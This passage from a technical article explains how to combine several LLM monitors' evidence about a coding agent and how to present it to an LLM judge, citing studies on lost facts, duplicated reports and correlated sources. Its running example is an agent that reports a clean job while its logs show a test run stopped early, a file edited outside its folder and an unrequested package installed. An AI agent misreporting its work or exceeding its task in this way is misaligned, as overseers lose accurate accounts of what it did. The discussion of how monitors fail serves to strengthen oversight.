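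Developers can use the upper limit to set thresholds safely. A developer with ten monitors who wants to stop at most 5% of sound jobs can allow each monitor a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the total will stay within 5% however the monitors' errors are related. At that rate, though, a monitor will ignore most weak clues. A sensible design therefore lets monitors act alone on strong evidence and pools the rest. A clue that multiplies the odds by 100 raises the probability for the coding job from 3.6% to 78.7%, so it justifies a stop on its own.

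### Facts lost before the judge reads them

A judge who reads facts can handle overlaps and combinations that a formula misses, but many facts won't reach a judge who sees only the end of a discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of writing several messages in a row. GPT-4.1 members who wrote three rounds without reading one another's messages dropped 19.2% of the most important facts in news stories, while groups in open discussion lost about two thirds.

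The facts that the groups kept were also vaguer than those they lost. GPT-5 rated each fact from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly compressed). The kept facts averaged 2.73 and the lost facts 2.33. The difference is modest, but the detail may be what matters in a log. A record that reads "some problems with testing" does not let a judge check whether a test run stopped early.

Wan and colleagues then gave groups the moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full account. The groups got about one in five wrong. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, since the single model might also get some of the cases wrong if it were run again.

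Mixing model families added little to the share of important facts that groups kept. Groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8%, while groups made up of only one of those models kept 56% on average. Groups of three GPT versions kept 35.7%, but Gemini and Qwen groups retain more facts than GPT groups even without mixing. A developer will preserve more facts by copying each monitor's original list into the record before any discussion starts than by mixing models.

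### Which facts to keep

When the lists are too long for the judge, a program has to leave some facts out. It could keep the facts that the fewest members mentioned, since groups tend to neglect them, or the facts most relevant to the decision. Imel and colleagues tested both policies on CrossProfile, their benchmark that changes who holds each fact without changing the fact's wording.

CrossProfile has 60 templates covering 12 kinds of decision, such as choosing a conference venue. Each template has four members, three options and 12 facts. Five facts support the right option, three are true but misleading, and four are irrelevant. In one template, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier. One misleading fact is that a wrong supplier passed every electrical safety inspection, and one helpful fact is that the same supplier took nine days to answer urgent repair calls.

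Imel and colleagues made each of the three groups of facts either shared or private, which gives eight arrangements per template and 480 tasks in total. If each favourable fact counts +1 and each unfavourable one −1, the right option always scores 2 and the others 0, so a reader who ignored which facts were shared and which were private would do equally well in all eight arrangements.

In scripted discussions, the members stated every fact. A program then selected facts totaling up to 60% of the full length, and a separate copy of the model decided from that selection. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last two columns, the irrelevant facts are private.

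| What the reader received | All eight arrangements | Helpful facts private, misleading facts shared | Helpful facts shared, misleading facts private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest facts first | 64.0% | 96.7% | 22.2% |
| Earliest facts first | 61.0% | 26.1% | 96.1% |
| Facts in random order | 64.5% | 53.9% | 76.1% |
| Relevant facts first | 72.6% | 74.4% | 67.2% |
| A written summary | 72.0% | 56.1% | 91.1% |
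| Every fact | 73.1% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| No facts | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

Keeping the rarest facts worked very well in the classic hidden profile (the middle column) and very badly when the misleading facts were private. On average it did no better than keeping facts at random. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the same reversal. HiddenBench has no misleading private facts, so a designer who tested this policy only there would have concluded that it works very well.

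Keeping relevant facts did better on average, but in the classic case it scored 20 to 32 points below keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are relevant too. A supplier's safety record bears on the choice even when it favours the wrong supplier, so the policy let about two of the three misleading facts back in. Even a filter that used the researchers' own relevance labels lost 23 to 31 points. In the coding job, the agent's clean summary is likewise as relevant as any of the clues.

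The balance of the facts that the judge received explained most of the results. Qwen2.5-7B was right 13.5% of the time when the facts favoured a competing option by two points, 76.0% when they favoured the right option by two points, and 96.2% when they favoured it by four or more. But a program can't select facts for that balance unless it already has the right answer. Written summaries are also risky, since Llama averaged 58.7% with them and 72.6% with every fact. If the judge can read the whole list of facts, the developer should provide all of it.

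### Labels that look like confirmation

In the classic case, Qwen readers chose correctly only 54.4% of the time and Llama readers 55.6%, even with every fact in front of them. Much of the error came from the labels on the list of facts. Each line began with the names of the members who had stated the fact, so a shared fact carried four names and a private fact one. Removing the names raised accuracy by 14.4 points for Qwen, 13.3 for Llama and 24.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which reached 97.2%. Reassigning the same labels to facts at random, without changing the order of the lines, raised accuracy by 12.8 points for both Qwen and Llama. The original labels must therefore have misled the readers, though the order may also have had an effect.

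Removing them hurts performance when the shared facts are helpful and the private ones are misleading. Qwen lost 10.6 points in that arrangement. A fact often deserves more trust when several people report it, if they observed it separately, but in CrossProfile the researchers had given everyone the same sentence. The three monitors likewise all receive the agent's summary, so a label showing that three monitors reported it would make one source look like three.

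*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found the same weakness in models judging news. It tested four models on false claims about invented people, reported either once or in three identical articles from different outlets. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three copies and a table of sources |
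|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

The two small judges treated copies as confirmation and did not respond significantly to the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report alone, but no less either. Gemini had accepted a single report 64% of the time, yet with the note it never accepted three copies. It had no way to tell true claims about these people from false ones, so it would have rejected true reports as well.

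In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues used a program to detect groups of copied reports and showed each judge only one report from each group. Every judge then accepted fewer of the copied lies, with drops of 10 to 24 points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The program compared wording and caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Monitors also rephrase what they read, so a program should match their entries by log line or event rather than by wording.

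### Sources and facts need separate counts

Telling the judge to count each source once can do harm, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows when. Models in the study had to estimate the probability of a hidden state from two sources that each gave three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, but the researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another.

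| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting each source once is right only in the last row. In the first row, where reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers were almost exact without it, but typically off by about 21 percentage points with it, because the models discarded good evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases, but its estimates improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate at a correlation of 0 and more accurate at 1. A developer should compare the judge's accuracy with and without the instruction, because a judge that follows it perfectly may do worse.

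A log is one source, but it can contain several separate facts. If the command log records both a test run that stopped early and a deleted backup, counting the log as one piece of evidence would discard one of those facts. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when several papers come from one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes their standard practice of linking the reports of one study and keeping the useful information from each.

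A judge that is told where the evidence comes from may not use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, varied whether the reports in a scenario came from independent evidence and measured how often models switched their choice. The net shift was 70.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. A small shift means that a label about independence may have no effect, though it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the scenarios had no single right answer.

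The same researchers found that judges may need a principle for weighing evidence as well as a structured list of it. They tested three Qwen models with the list alone, then with the principle added. In the two larger models, adding the principle increased the influence of a source's past reliability by 39.2 and 47.2 points. The smallest model showed no comparable change.

### A record for the judge

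For the coding job, these results suggest a record with four steps:

1. List each fact once, in the monitor's original words, however many monitors reported it.
2. Give the source of each fact, with a log line that a program has checked.
3. Mark any entry that rests on the same event as another entry.
4. Have the judge estimate the chance of a fault from this record before seeing any monitor's vote or probability.

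If the command log also shows the installation of the unrequested package, the record has five entries.

| Fact | Source | Same event as another entry? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent describes a clean job | Agent's summary | No |
| A test run stopped early | Command log | No |
| The agent edited a file outside its folder | File comparison | No |
| The agent downloaded an unrequested package | Download record | Yes, the package |
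| The agent installed an unrequested package | Command log | Yes, the package |

A judge who treats the last two entries as one clue reaches 70.3%, whereas counting them as two would give 90.5%. The summary appears once, and the table doesn't show how many monitors read it. But the judge needs to know that the agent wrote it, because the agent is the system under inspection.

The first step has the best support. Metales and colleagues tested removing copied reports, and Imel and colleagues tested removing holder labels, though neither experiment used monitors' logs. Source tables helped three of the four news judges and had no significant effect on phi4. The program's check matters because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models change how much weight they give evidence based on its claimed source, even when nothing confirms the claim. Results for the third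 step are mixed, since small judges ignored the note about copies and Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it.

The fourth step has only indirect support. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people chose worse after learning others' preferences. Imel and colleagues tried something similar with language models on HiddenBench. They changed the instructions for the first round of messages, then had a reader decide from the transcript. When the instructions banned recommendations, accuracy rose by 9.7 points with Llama and fell by 7.7 with Qwen. When the instructions told members to state concrete observations before recommending anything, accuracy rose by 25.1 points with Llama and 5.6 with Qwen, though the gain for Qwen could be chance. Getting members to state facts seems to matter more than stopping them from sharing opinions.

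No experiment described here tests all four steps together, and Wan and colleagues mention shared evidence ledgers only as an idea for future work. A developer can still easily test the last step by recording the judge's estimate, revealing the three monitors' votes to let the job through, and asking for the estimate again. The votes give the judge no new information, because the record already showed that no monitor had enough evidence to stop the job alone. If the estimate falls anyway, the developer should use the first one.
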